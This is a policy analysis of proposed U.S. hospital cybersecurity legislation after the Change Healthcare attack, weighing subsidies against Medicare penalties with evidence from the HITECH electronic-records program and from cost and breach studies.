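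The U.S. Senate text would have HHS write minimum requirements for everyone and enhanced requirements for organizations that are important to national security or of "systemic importance," meaning that their failure would have "a debilitating impact on access to health care or the stability" of the national health system. HHS would decide which organizations had to meet the enhanced requirements and notify them, and they could not challenge its selection method in court. HHS would have to review both sets of requirements at least every two years.

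Title I relies less on trust than the hospital program in Title II does. Each organization would have to:

- hire an independent auditor every year
- analyze its security risks, including those that come from its business associates
- write a plan for recovering from an attack or other failure, whether in its own systems or a business associate's
- run a yearly stress test, a realistic simulation of whether it could restore essential functions
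- publish a statement, signed by its chief executive and its head of security, that it complies with the rules

HHS could waive these duties where the burden clearly outweighed the benefit, taking into account an organization's revenue and how much data it handles. A waiver would not lift the minimum requirements. HHS would also audit at least 20 organizations a year, using systemic importance as one criterion for choosing them. It would charge the industry a fee proportional to revenue to pay for enforcement.

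An organization that filed a report late could be fined up to $5,000 a day. A year's delay would cost at most about $1.8 million, which is less than UnitedHealth's revenue for three minutes. Executives would have more to fear from the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly submits a false report. The bill also sets minimum fines of $500 to $250,000 for each violation of the security rules, depending on fault, and removes the existing upper limits on fines. By comparison, the HHS Office for Civil Rights collected $7.8 million from 12 breach cases in 2024, an average of about $650,000.

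### What Title I would have required of Change, and when

Change would almost certainly have counted as systemically important. It would have faced both sets of rules and received no subsidy. The duties would have started in stages, and the table shows how early Congress would have had to act for each to apply on the day of the break-in.

| Duty | Starts after enactment | If enacted when introduced, September 25, 2024 | Latest enactment to apply by February 12, 2024 |
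|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 180 days | March 2025 | August 2023 |
| Minimum and enhanced requirements | 2 years | September 2026 | February 2022 |
| Stress tests and signed statements | 3 years | September 2027 | February 2021 |
| Audits by HHS | 4 years | September 2028 | February 2020 |

The audits could start early because auditors would at first use HHS's existing performance goals. But HHS published those goals only in January 2024, weeks before the attack. Even if the law had passed in August 2023, Change's auditors would have had no goals to check against until then.

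Even if all of Title I had been in force, Change might have passed its audit without securing the portal. An auditor checking the essential goals should have looked for multifactor authentication on remote access, and a careful one would have found that the portal lacked it. But the auditor could still have certified Change if it was carrying out "an appropriate plan" to fix the problem in good time, and UnitedHealth was already upgrading the server.

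Audits can also miss security gaps. UnitedHealth held certifications under HITRUST, a private security framework, for some of Change's systems. When a senator asked whether the certification audits had found the missing authentication, the company described the framework and did not answer the question.

The signed statement would have been harder to satisfy, because it has to confirm that the organization complies now, not just that it plans to. It would have given two executives a personal reason to ask for a list of every server open to the internet. But an executive risks prison only by knowingly signing a false statement, so one who never asked about old servers would be safer from prosecution than one who asked and signed anyway.

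A stress test would have addressed the outage, which did more damage to hospitals than the theft of data. Change Healthcare would have had to simulate losing its systems and measure how well it could restore claims and payments. But the bill sets no maximum recovery time and only requires an organization to record whether it changed its plan after the test. HHS would have had to add a stricter standard in its rules.

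Title I's minimum requirements would also apply to hospitals, because they are covered entities, and this complicates the plan to offer subsidies before penalties. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, hospitals would have had to comply from September 25, 2026, six days before the first subsidies became available. The Medicare penalties would still have been two years away, but HHS could have fined hospitals under HIPAA immediately, with some allowance for their size and good faith.

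### Needy and systemically important organizations

Title II of S. 5218 pays hospitals that are likely to be short of money or hard to replace locally, while Title I puts the strictest rules on organizations whose failure would hurt the whole country, regardless of what they can afford. A 20-bed rural hospital may need help to buy basic security, but its failure would not stop payments in other states. A failure at Change could have stopped them, but its owner, UnitedHealth, earned billions, so a subsidy would mostly have paid for work that UnitedHealth could fund itself.

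UnitedHealth accepted this division, at least in public. Witty supported mandatory minimum standards for the industry and asked for funding only for institutions that needed help, such as rural hospitals. He was less willing to agree that size was a danger. When asked whether the company had become a particular vulnerability, UnitedHealth replied that its resources made the system safer. Those resources did help the recovery, since a smaller owner could hardly have lent providers $9 billion. But UnitedHealth had owned Change Healthcare for 16 months and, despite its resources, had not protected the portal.

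Some organizations could be both short of money and important to the health system. A small software company, for example, might run the only records system that hundreds of rural hospitals can afford, but have little to spend on security. The bill would hold it to the same minimum requirements as everyone else, and perhaps the enhanced ones, but Title II pays only hospitals. HHS could waive the audits and stress tests to save the company money, but its customers would then know even less about how well it was protected.

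## Why pay first and penalize later, and has it worked before?

The arguments for paying hospitals to improve their security before penalizing them are partly practical and partly political. Congress could instead just set a deadline and enforce it with cuts to Medicare payments, which would cost the trust fund nothing. But it has paid first once before, on a much larger scale and for the same reasons, when it wanted hospitals and doctors to replace paper records with electronic ones.

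### The case for paying first

Some hospitals cannot pay for security up front. A rural hospital with a thin margin may not have a few hundred thousand dollars to spare, and a bank has little reason to lend for something that brings in no revenue. If Medicare penalized that hospital without helping it first, it would still lack the safeguards and have less money to buy them the next year.

Even hospitals with enough money need time to improve their security. If thousands of them had to buy the same products and hire from the same small pool of specialists in one year, prices and salaries would rise, and suppliers would probably get to remote hospitals last. CMS ran into a similar problem in 2026 with its plan to require hospitals to request insurers' approval for treatments electronically from 2027. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital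 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) reports that some commenters wanted 12 to 18 months to develop, certify and install the latest version of the software. They expected most hospitals to start using it only in late 2027 or 2028. CMS made the requirement optional for the first year.

Subsidies can also win political support for penalties. A legislator with a struggling rural hospital in the district can vote for a penalty more easily if a subsidy comes first. But the subsidy has to be large enough, and those offered in 2024 did not win over the American Hospital Association.

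The last argument is that a known future penalty makes the subsidy worth taking. A subsidy that covers half the cost may still leave a hospital paying more than the safeguards are worth to it, but the prospect of avoiding a penalty can make the remaining cost worthwhile. The government then needs less money than it would with subsidies alone, and a smaller penalty than it would with penalties alone.

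### The case against

Announcing a subsidy gives organizations a reason to wait for it. Under the 2024 schedule, a hospital planning to buy security software in 2025 might have waited until October 2026 in the hope that Medicare would pay. The government can remove this incentive by also paying hospitals that already have the practices, but then it spends part of its money on work already done.

The subsidy also pays for work that hospitals were about to do. A hospital that would have bought multifactor authentication next year will still accept a payment for it. The faster a practice is already spreading, the more of the subsidy goes to hospitals like this one.

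The government may never impose the penalties. It pays the subsidies in the early years and leaves the penalties to a later Congress, and often to a later president. By then, the hospitals that found the practices easy to adopt will have adopted them. Those left will tend to be small, rural and poor, and cutting their Medicare income will look harsh. A threat that is useful to announce can be unattractive to carry out, which economists call a time inconsistency problem. Hospitals can foresee this, and if many do nothing because they expect Congress to back down, Congress will have more hospitals to punish and more reason to back down.

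### When a hospital would adopt

A simple rule brings these arguments together. A hospital adopts the practices now if

C < S + p × F

where:

- C is the net cost, meaning what the practices cost minus what the hospital expects to save through fewer attacks
- S is the subsidy for adopting
- p is the chance, in the hospital's view, that Medicare will actually impose the penalty
- F is the total of the penalties the hospital would avoid, with later ones counting for less because money in the future is worth less than money now

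As an illustration, suppose the practices cost a hospital $1.5 million over seven years, in today's money, and save it $100,000 through fewer attacks, for a net cost of $1.4 million. Suppose also that the subsidy is $400,000, and that a hospital that does not adopt the practices pays a $400,000 penalty at the start of each year from the third to the seventh. Those five penalties total $2 million, or about $1.65 million when discounted by 5 percent a year.

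| Situation | Subsidy plus expected penalties avoided | Adopts at a net cost of $1.4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy and a certain penalty | $2.05 million | Yes |
| Subsidy and a 50 percent chance of the penalty | $1.22 million | No |
| Subsidy and a certain penalty that starts two years late | $1.34 million | No |
| Certain penalty, no subsidy | $1.65 million | Yes |
| Subsidy, no penalty | $0.4 million | No |

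With the subsidy, this hospital adopts if it thinks the chance of a penalty is at least 61 percent, compared with 85 percent without it, so the subsidy makes up for some doubt about the penalty. Delay can prevent adoption just as doubt can. If the first penalty comes two years late, a hospital that looks only seven years ahead will not adopt, even if it is certain that the remaining penalties will come.

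The calculation assumes that a hospital gets the subsidy only if it adopts the practices. S. 5218 has no such condition, so a hospital short of cash would get help but have no added reason to spend it on security. The hospital in the example would again need to be 85 percent sure of the penalty to adopt the practices.

The rule compares only adopting now with never adopting, but a hospital can also wait until just before the first penalty. By then it will have a better idea of whether Congress is serious and will have saved two years of running costs. To discourage waiting, the government can offer less money to hospitals that start late.

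### How the HITECH program worked

Congress used such a schedule in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of February 2009, part of that year's economic stimulus. The act paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records and later cut Medicare payments to those that had not. To qualify for the incentive payments, they had to attest to "meaningful use" of a certified records system, which meant using it for specified tasks. CMS planned three stages with increasingly strict standards, as *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* explains. In the first stage, for example, a doctor had to send more than 40 percent of prescriptions electronically and record allergies for more than 80 percent of patients.

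Medicare began paying in May 2011, then began cutting hospitals' rates in October 2014 and doctors' fees in January 2015. Hospitals had more than five and a half years between the HITECH Act's passage in February 2009 and the first cuts, about a year longer than under the 2024 budget request. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), a doctor who first qualified in 2011 could receive up to $43,720 from Medicare over five years. The maximum fell to $38,220 for doctors who first qualified in 2013 and $23,520 for those who first qualified in 2014, and those who qualified later received nothing.

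Medicare paid only after a provider had attested to using the system, so the provider had to finance the purchase first. Medicaid was more generous and, in the first year, paid providers that had only adopted, implemented or upgraded a system. The government also funded technical help, which *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption* puts at $657 million for 62 regional centers.

The whole program paid out $38.4 billion, according to CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018). Of this, $21.8 billion went to 5,007 hospitals, an average of about $4.3 million each.

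| Program year | Hospitals paid | Paid to hospitals | Paid to all providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,327 | $3.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2012 | 3,346 | $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2013 | 4,277 | $6.3 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2014 | 4,272 | $4.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2015 | 3,120 | $2.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2016 | 1,665 | $0.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2017 | 200 | $0.03 billion | $0.3 billion |

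Once the money was available, most hospitals did not wait. About 85 percent of those that ever registered did so in 2011 or 2012.

### How much of the adoption the program caused

The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. But computer use was growing generally, so part of this rise would have happened without the payments and penalties.

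The health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated the program's effect by comparing hospitals that were eligible for the money with specialist hospitals that were not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. They followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

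The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. If both groups would otherwise have sped up equally, the program added the difference between their increases of 11 and 3.2 points, or almost 8 points a year. Adler-Milstein concluded that governments should perhaps use incentives more widely where markets fail, and the National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* presents the act as a possible model for other valuable technologies.

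Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody were less impressed by the program. Their 2015 paper, *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, studied independent hospitals, meaning those outside chains. Adoption of electronic medical records at these hospitals rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimate that without the program it would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent by 2013, so the program sped up adoption by about two years.

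The two studies clearly measure adoption differently, since one starts from 48 percent and the broader figure for the same year is 9.4 percent. But their estimates for 2011, the first year of payments, are similar, at about 8 and 10 percentage points. They differ on what would have happened after that without the payments. Adoption at the ineligible hospitals stayed low, which suggests that general hospitals would have remained far behind for years without the money. But a psychiatric hospital orders fewer scans and lab tests than a general hospital and has less use for a records system, so it may be a poor guide. Dranove and colleagues' date of 2013 is also a projection. The program clearly sped up adoption, but these studies do not show by how many years.

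The subsidies for electronic records show how much a government can spend on hospitals that would have acted anyway. Dranove and colleagues estimate that 77 of every 100 independent hospitals had electronic records in 2011, but only 10 of those 77 had them because of the program. Since the money was available to all hospitals, each additional adoption cost an estimated $48 million, about 11 times the average payment.

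The first round of the 2024 cybersecurity plan would probably have done better on this measure because it reserved the money for high-need hospitals, which are less likely to adopt on their own. If about one in eight recipients adopted because of the program, as with records, each additional adoption would cost about $3 million. If half did, it would cost $800,000. The second round, open to every hospital, would have had the same weakness as HITECH.

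### Who paid the penalties

Fierce Healthcare's *CMS to hit 257,000 docs with Meaningful Use penalties* reported that just over 200 hospitals began losing Medicare money under the penalties in October 2014. About 4,800 hospitals had registered for the subsidies.

Doctors and other professionals, such as dentists and optometrists, complied far less often. Medicare cut the fees of about 257,000 of them by 1 percent in 2015, and 28,000 of those lost another 1 percent for not prescribing electronically. The total number penalized fell to 209,000 in 2016, when the cut was 2 percent, and to 171,000 in 2017, when it was 3 percent, according to Health Data Management's *171K clinicians facing MU payment reductions in 2017*.

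The decision rule helps explain the difference. Healthcare Dive reported an estimated $200 million in penalties on professionals in 2015, or about $780 each. A third of those penalized stood to lose $250 or less, according to CMS's *Medicare & Medicaid EHR Incentive Programs* (2015), a set of slides for a federal advisory committee. Penalties that small gave them little reason to buy a records system. A CMS official suggested that some of the doctors were close to retirement and preferred paper.

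The dollar amounts grew as the penalty percentage rose. CMS's *2016 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* describes the "vast majority" of professionals as losing less than $1,000 in 2016, but its breakdown puts that share at 56 percent, with another 30 percent losing $5,000 or more.

Hospitals had far more at stake, and nearly all of them complied. They had also received much larger subsidies, so we can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the money. Still, the comparison is a bad sign for the weakest penalties in S. 5218, which would start at much less than one security employee's salary for the average critical access hospital.

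### How the requirements became easier

Congress and CMS kept the penalties but made them easier to avoid. For the 2015 penalties, CMS approved about 55,000 hardship exemptions for professionals and denied about 2,000. Many of the professionals it denied had already met the requirements. The grounds for an exemption later included poor internet access, a change of software vendor and CMS's late publication of its rules. Radiologists, pathologists and anesthesiologists were exempt without having to apply.

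CMS also reduced what providers had to prove. In October 2015 it cut that year's reporting period from 12 months to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Congress passes bill allowing group exemptions from meaningful use penalties*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals complained that the change came too late to help them, so in December Congress passed a law making exemptions from the 2017 penalties much easier to get. Any physician who applied could get one, according to Farouk's *Bill gives blanket approval for meaningful use exemptions*. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS could now approve applications in batches and that hospitals had until April 15 to apply. Medicare still penalized 171,000 professionals in 2017, most of whom had probably never applied for an exemption.

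In April 2015, less than four months after the first cuts, Congress voted to end the separate penalty for doctors after 2018 and make their use of electronic records part of a broader scoring system.

The penalty for hospitals has lasted 12 years. HFMA notes that the penalties over records and quality data together lower the average rate increase for fiscal 2027 by only about 0.1 percentage points, so few hospitals can be failing to meet the requirements. Hospitals can still get hardship exceptions for up to five years.

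But CMS repeatedly slowed the move to harder requirements. Of the 2,389 hospitals due to report at the second stage for 2014, 1,815 had done so by February 2015. For 2018, CMS let hospitals continue with a modified version of that stage and report on only 90 days, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases FY 2018 inpatient PPS final rule* (2017).

This history suggests that hospitals should take a threatened Medicare penalty seriously, because they cannot count on Congress to cancel it. They can more reasonably expect the government to relax the requirement or postpone its harder parts, which in the cybersecurity plan would be the enhanced practices, such as dividing the network into segments. A hospital that remembered HITECH might reasonably have adopted the essential practices on time and waited to see whether CMS would insist on the rest.

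### Attestations without evidence

Providers in the HITECH program reported their own compliance through a website, as hospitals would under Title II of S. 5218. The HHS Office of Inspector General tested this system by requesting evidence of compliance from 100 professionals, chosen at random from the 250,470 whom Medicare had paid between May 2011 and June 2014.

Of the 100 doctors sampled, fourteen had received money for which they did not qualify. Twelve of them could not produce documents to support what they had attested. Another had reported on 90 days of patient visits instead of the required full year. The last had seen less than 20 percent of his patients at a location with a certified system, when the minimum was 50 percent. From this sample, the auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12 percent of the total. The estimate is rough because the sample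 was small, and a missing document does not prove that a doctor lied, since some may have done the work and lost the paperwork.

The auditors blamed the errors partly on CMS, which had done only "minimal" reviews of documents. CMS replied that it already aimed its audits at the riskiest cases. The auditors said those audits were missing errors like the ones in their sample, and they wanted CMS to check providers at random too.

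Hospitals did much better. In a later audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that Medicare had paid hospitals $93.6 million in error, less than 1 percent of the $10.8 billion total. Seventeen earlier audits of Medicaid payments had found $66.7 million in overpayments, caused by mistakes in calculating what hospitals were due. Hospitals usually have staff to keep such records, while a doctor's office may not. A 20-bed hospital could fall somewhere in between.

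### Owning records systems and exchanging data

The program was supposed to get patient records onto computers and help hospitals share them, since a patient's history is most useful when the next hospital can read it. Sharing progressed much more slowly.

The CMS slides include results from hospitals that had reached the second stage by the end of 2014. The median hospital recorded vital signs electronically for 98 percent of its patients, but when patients moved to another provider, it sent a summary of their care electronically only 29 percent of the time. CMS had set the passing mark at 80 percent for vital signs and 10 percent for electronic summaries, so it had required little exchange.

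*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98 percent of hospitals took part in the program, but that some critics called it an exercise in checking boxes. In their view, the requirements dealt with processes, such as counting messages, and too little with results. Hospitals adopted the basic functions but were slower to use their systems for decisions or to share data. The economist Marlow was harsher, concluding in *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?* that the subsidies largely failed to produce the innovation and efficiency they were meant to encourage. His conclusion is compatible with Adler-Milstein and Jha's, because a program can greatly increase the use of a technology and still disappoint those who expected it to improve the whole system.

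Small and rural hospitals lagged even with the subsidies. Using data up to 2014, AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist* reported that these hospitals had adopted fewer systems just as the penalties were starting. More than 90 percent of hospitals now have electronic records, but *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* describes lasting gaps in the more advanced functions. *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals* compared hospitals in poorer and richer areas and found that size and rural location accounted for much of the gap in data exchange.

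CMS is still revising the requirement that hospitals exchange records. A hospital can now meet it either by attesting that it takes part in a network that shares records or by reporting how often it sends and receives individual patients' summaries. CMS wanted to drop the reporting option from 2028, but postponed the change to 2029 after commenters asked for more time and warned that small and rural hospitals in particular might not be connected to a network.

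### Why the precedent may not carry over

HITECH paid the average hospital $4.3 million, while the cybersecurity plan would have paid high-need hospitals an average of $400,000. Comparing only these sums is somewhat misleading, because the essential security practices cost less than a new records system and the decision rule depends on the share of the cost that the subsidy covers. But a hospital with costs similar to those in the example would still have to cover most of them itself, and S. 5218 would threaten it with a smaller penalty than HITECH did.

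Records systems were also easier to check. A hospital bought a certified product and gave CMS its certification number. Doctors and nurses used the system all day, and the software counted how often. A hospital that still used paper charts could not easily hide it.

Security has no single product to certify, and much of it is invisible when it works. A hospital could report the percentage of its systems that use multifactor authentication, but that figure would be wrong if its list of systems left out an old server like the one at Change Healthcare. Security also decays in a way that adoption of a records system did not. A hospital that installed a records system in 2012 still had one in 2015, but even if it had fixed every known flaw in its software in 2012, the software would have had many new ones by 2015.

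HITECH included a small test of whether attestation works for security. Its first-stage requirements for doctors included analyzing the risks to their electronic data and correcting any weaknesses. When the inspector general's auditors asked for documents, the one most often missing was the risk assessment, which 6 of the 100 professionals could not produce.

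## Would the money and the penalties have made hospitals safer?

An average of $400,000 would probably have paid for a useful first round of repairs at most high-need hospitals, but it would not have paid for keeping the new defenses running. The effect on attacks is harder to judge, because research on security requirements finds that security measures help less when hospitals adopt them only to comply.

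### What $400,000 would cover

Microsoft has published the lowest estimate of what a hospital needs. The company put the cost of raising a rural hospital to basic standards at $30,000 to $40,000, and the cost for all 2,100 or so rural hospitals at $70 million to $75 million, Jones reported for the technology site The Register. The first round of the 2024 plan offered more than ten times as much. But Microsoft's estimate covers only fixes such as multifactor authentication, a single system for managing logins and separate accounts for administrators, which stop the most common attacks. HHS's essential goals also include training staff, planning for an attack and setting requirements for vendors. Microsoft sells security products to hospitals, so it knows the prices but also has a reason to make the job look affordable.

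Microsoft's estimate covered a one-time repair, which the company acknowledged would not be enough on its own, according to McKeon. Hospitals also face recurring expenses, as Microsoft's own aid program shows. More than 550 rural hospitals had registered for the program by February 2025. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a Microsoft white paper (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), describes free security assessments, discounts of up to 75 percent for some independent hospitals, and a free year of the company's most advanced security software for existing customers. A hospital that takes the free year must pay for the software in the second year or go without it.

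New York State arrived at much higher figures when it drafted security rules for its hospitals. Based on early conversations with hospitals, the state health department estimated that an effective security program costs $250,000 to $10 million to set up and $50,000 to $2 million or more a year to run. New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Revised Proposed Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) reprints the department's analysis. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2024) quoted the same range that December.

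The table compares the average federal subsidy with New York's figures over seven years, from the first subsidies in fiscal 2027 to the full penalty under S. 5218 in fiscal 2033. It uses the lowest set-up cost, $250,000, for every hospital, so it overstates how generous the subsidy would be at larger hospitals.

| Hospital size | Yearly running cost | Seven-year cost | Share covered by $400,000 |
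|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 acute or intensive care beds | $50,000 to $200,000 | $600,000 to $1.65 million | 24 to 67 percent |
| 10 to 100 beds | $200,000 to $500,000 | $1.65 million to $3.75 million | 11 to 24 percent |
| More than 100 beds | $2 million | $14.25 million | 3 percent |

The subsidy would probably have achieved more than these shares suggest. New York estimated the cost of a whole program, and most hospitals already pay for parts of one. Its rule also requires more than HHS's essential goals do, including a chief information security officer and regular testing. Still, running costs make up most of the total in every row of the table, and the federal plan had no money for the essential practices after fiscal 2028.

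New York offered its hospitals more, releasing $650 million in grants in January 2024 for health care technology, including security. If all of it had gone to the 191 hospitals in the department's estimate, each would have received $3.4 million on average, more than eight times the federal average. That would have covered only about two and a half years of running costs, based on the department's figures.

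The federal government's estimate suggests the opposite. In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule, which would require multifactor authentication, encryption, network segmentation and yearly compliance audits. HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Employers that sponsor health plans would bear about half of the first-year cost. The organizations that HIPAA covers directly would each pay an average of only $1,235 a year.

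HHS got such a low figure by counting hours of work and averaging them over 1.8 million organizations, fewer than one in 200 of which are hospitals. It assumed that an average organization needs 1.5 hours to install multifactor authentication and 4.5 hours to divide its network into segments, which comes to $180 and $540 at HHS's rate of about $120 an hour. HHS counted both as one-time costs because it expected almost no extra work to maintain either safeguard. These hours may be realistic for a dentist with four computers, but a hospital has to fit the same safeguards around scanners, infusion pumps and old software that may not support them. HHS also included no price for equipment or software.

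If HHS's average applied to hospitals, $400,000 would cover the cost of the new rule for three centuries. If New York's figures are right, the same amount would pay for a 50-bed hospital's security program for one or two years. New York's estimate deserves more weight because the state's health department asked hospitals about their costs and grouped the hospitals by size.

The second round of federal money looks less adequate under almost any assumption. Its $110,000 per hospital was for the enhanced practices, which include detecting intruders, collecting logs and testing defenses. Staff have to do this work every week. At New York's rates, the money would last a hospital with 10 to 100 beds between three and seven months.

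Reliable figures on what hospitals already spend on security would help settle the question, but those in circulation are old. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Request for Information* (2026), a think tank's submission to HHS, repeats a claim, based on a 2015 survey, that most health care organizations spend less than 10 percent of their technology budgets on security.

### The cost of an attack

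A successful attack can cost far more than any of these programs. Burchfield and colleagues describe a 2020 ransomware attack on Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in southern Oregon, 72 miles from the next hospital. Sky Lakes worked on paper for 28 days and had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers. Entering the paper records into its systems took six months, even with extra staff. The hospital refused to pay a ransom and spent $10 million on the recovery, the equivalent of 25 average subsidies.

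New York's health department argued that weeks of downtime cost more than a year of prevention. But a hospital pays for prevention every year and may never suffer an attack. McGlave and colleagues found an attack rate of about 0.7 percent a year for 2016 to 2021. At that rate, attacks as costly as the one on Sky Lakes would cost a hospital an average of $70,000 a year. Even at twice that rate, the expected loss would be lower than New York's lowest estimate of what prevention would cost a hospital the size of Sky Lakes. The case for a full program therefore depends on the harm to patients.

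### Do security requirements prevent breaches?

Security spending may not make a hospital safer if staff install a product and then ignore it. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied this problem in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) by comparing investments that health care organizations made before a breach with those they made in response to one. They used a survival model, which estimates how long organizations go before a failure. Proactive investments were associated with fewer failures, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure, such as regulation, had prompted them.

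This result weakens the case for a plan built on penalties, but it does not show that requirements are useless. Organizations that invest voluntarily may also be better managed, which would reduce breaches even without the investment. And even if a safeguard works less well in a reluctant hospital, it may still help one that would otherwise do nothing.

Corey Angst and colleagues looked more directly at adoption for show in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They combined data on more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time and what kind of institutions they were. They interpreted one group as "symbolic" adopters, which take up a practice mainly to look legitimate, and the other as "substantive" adopters, which build it into their daily work.

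Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more at the substantive adopters, and only after some time. Smaller hospitals and those in smaller systems were more likely to be symbolic adopters. Many of the high-need hospitals in the 2024 plan are of this kind, so the first $800 million might have gone disproportionately to places where security spending had reduced breaches least. However, the researchers inferred the hospitals' attitudes from their characteristics and did not observe how staff used the technology. A small hospital may look like a symbolic adopter because it has only one technician, in which case money for staff would help.

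Kwon and Johnson later studied the HITECH program itself in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). They compared how breaches changed at hospitals that had attested to the first stage of meaningful use and at matched hospitals that had not. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. HITECH's security requirements were much less extensive than HHS's performance goals, so the goals might have more effect. But the fading effect fits the concern that hospitals prepare for the deadline and then turn to other things.

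Federal officials have not produced a better estimate. In its HIPAA proposal, HHS considered the frequency of breaches too hard to predict, so it calculated how far breaches would have to fall for the rule to pay for itself. For the organizations that HIPAA covers, the number of people affected would have to fall by 7 to 16 percent, or the number of large breaches by 30 to 59 percent. These ranges are far apart because HHS used a cost of about $500 per person affected in the first calculation and up to about $11 million per incident in the second. In a bad year, a large breach affects nearly 100,000 people on average, so the first method makes it more than four times as expensive as the second.

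HHS estimated that encryption, penetration testing, multifactor authentication, staff training and better compliance would cut the cost of a large breach by 23.6 percent. It got this number by adding up the savings that a yearly industry survey associates with each measure. The survey covers companies in all industries, and the sum would be too high if the measures overlap. HHS put the saving at $2.6 million per breach, which would come to $1.7 billion in a year with 669 large breaches, while the rule would cost the covered organizations about $2.25 billion. To make up the difference, the rule would have to prevent breaches or bring benefits that HHS did not price, such as fewer interruptions to patients' care.

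The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that insurance premiums grew one-third more slowly for health care organizations that used the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so this is some evidence that those organizations were at lower risk. But the survey had only 58 respondents, and better-run organizations may be more likely both to adopt a framework and to negotiate a good price.

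### Attestation and testing

No one can say with much confidence how many hospitals already meet HHS's goals. A yearly benchmarking study measures coverage of the goals, but it relies on self-reported data, according to KLAS Research, which helps produce it. The 2025 edition had 69 participants (CHIME, 2025), and the next had 54 (Censinet, *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary*, 2026). Organizations that volunteer for such a study are probably more interested in security than the rest.

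Security companies sent by Microsoft's program examined more than 250 rural hospitals and found large gaps, according to Teiss' *Microsoft*, a short news summary. Sixty-two percent lacked essential protections such as email security, multifactor authentication and network segmentation. Only 43 percent regularly scanned for weaknesses or applied updates on time, and only 29 percent kept administrators' accounts separate from ordinary ones. These hospitals had asked for help, so they may not represent all rural hospitals. But the results suggest that the 2024 plan would have paid for much work that hospitals had not yet done.

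S. 5218 would have relied on attestation for the Medicare penalty, although the HITECH audits had already found providers who could not document what they had attested. A signed statement takes little work and makes someone responsible for the answer. It is most reliable for simple facts, such as whether the hospital has a written response plan, and much less reliable for a claim about every computer on a network.

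A penetration test can find weaknesses the hospital has missed. Specialists try to break in as a criminal would, and report how far they got. A test of remote access might have found a portal like the one at Change Healthcare, regardless of what the company's policy required. HHS wanted to require such tests of every organization under HIPAA, and estimated that they would take an average of three hours a year and ten at most, or up to $1,200 at $120 an hour. A real test of a hospital would surely take longer, but even at $20,000 it would cost only 5 percent of the average subsidy.

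A test is also limited to the systems the testers can examine in the time they have, and a hospital can fall behind on updates the next month. If Medicare penalized poor results, hospitals would have a reason to hire lenient testers. Medicare could avoid this by choosing the testers itself, or by penalizing a hospital only for failing to fix what a test found. The second approach would probably suit small hospitals better, since a bad first result would give them a list of repairs and time to make them instead of a fine.

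### Would penalties weaken the weakest hospitals?

The American Hospital Association objects that Medicare cuts would leave hospitals less money for cybersecurity, which is plausible for a hospital close to insolvency. St. Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed after an attack stopped it from submitting insurance claims for 14 weeks, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The hospital had other financial troubles, but its case shows how little some hospitals have in reserve. More than 130 rural hospitals have closed since 2010, for many reasons.

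The proposed penalties would take very different shares of a hospital's surplus. Suppose the general hospital in the earlier example, with $50 million in Medicare base payments, gets a quarter of its revenue from them. At the 1.5 percent operating margin typical of the most rural counties, it would have a surplus of $3 million a year. The bill's first penalty, $125,000, would take 4 percent of that, and its full penalty of $1 million would take a third. Under the budget request, the hospital could lose $1.6 million in the first year, more than half of its surplus.

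The bill's gradual cuts therefore address much of the association's objection. A hospital that was a year late would lose little and would have time to catch up before the cuts became severe.

For critical access hospitals, the penalty looks too weak. Under the bill, the average one would eventually lose about $90,000 a year. At New York's rates, a hospital with 10 to 25 beds would need at least $200,000 a year to run a full security program. Medicare's cost-based payments would cover part of that. If they covered 40 percent, the hospital would still have to find about $120,000 a year. Paying the penalty would be cheaper, unless the hospital already had much of the program in place. The 1 percent cap protects these hospitals from ruin, but it also removes much of their financial reason to comply.

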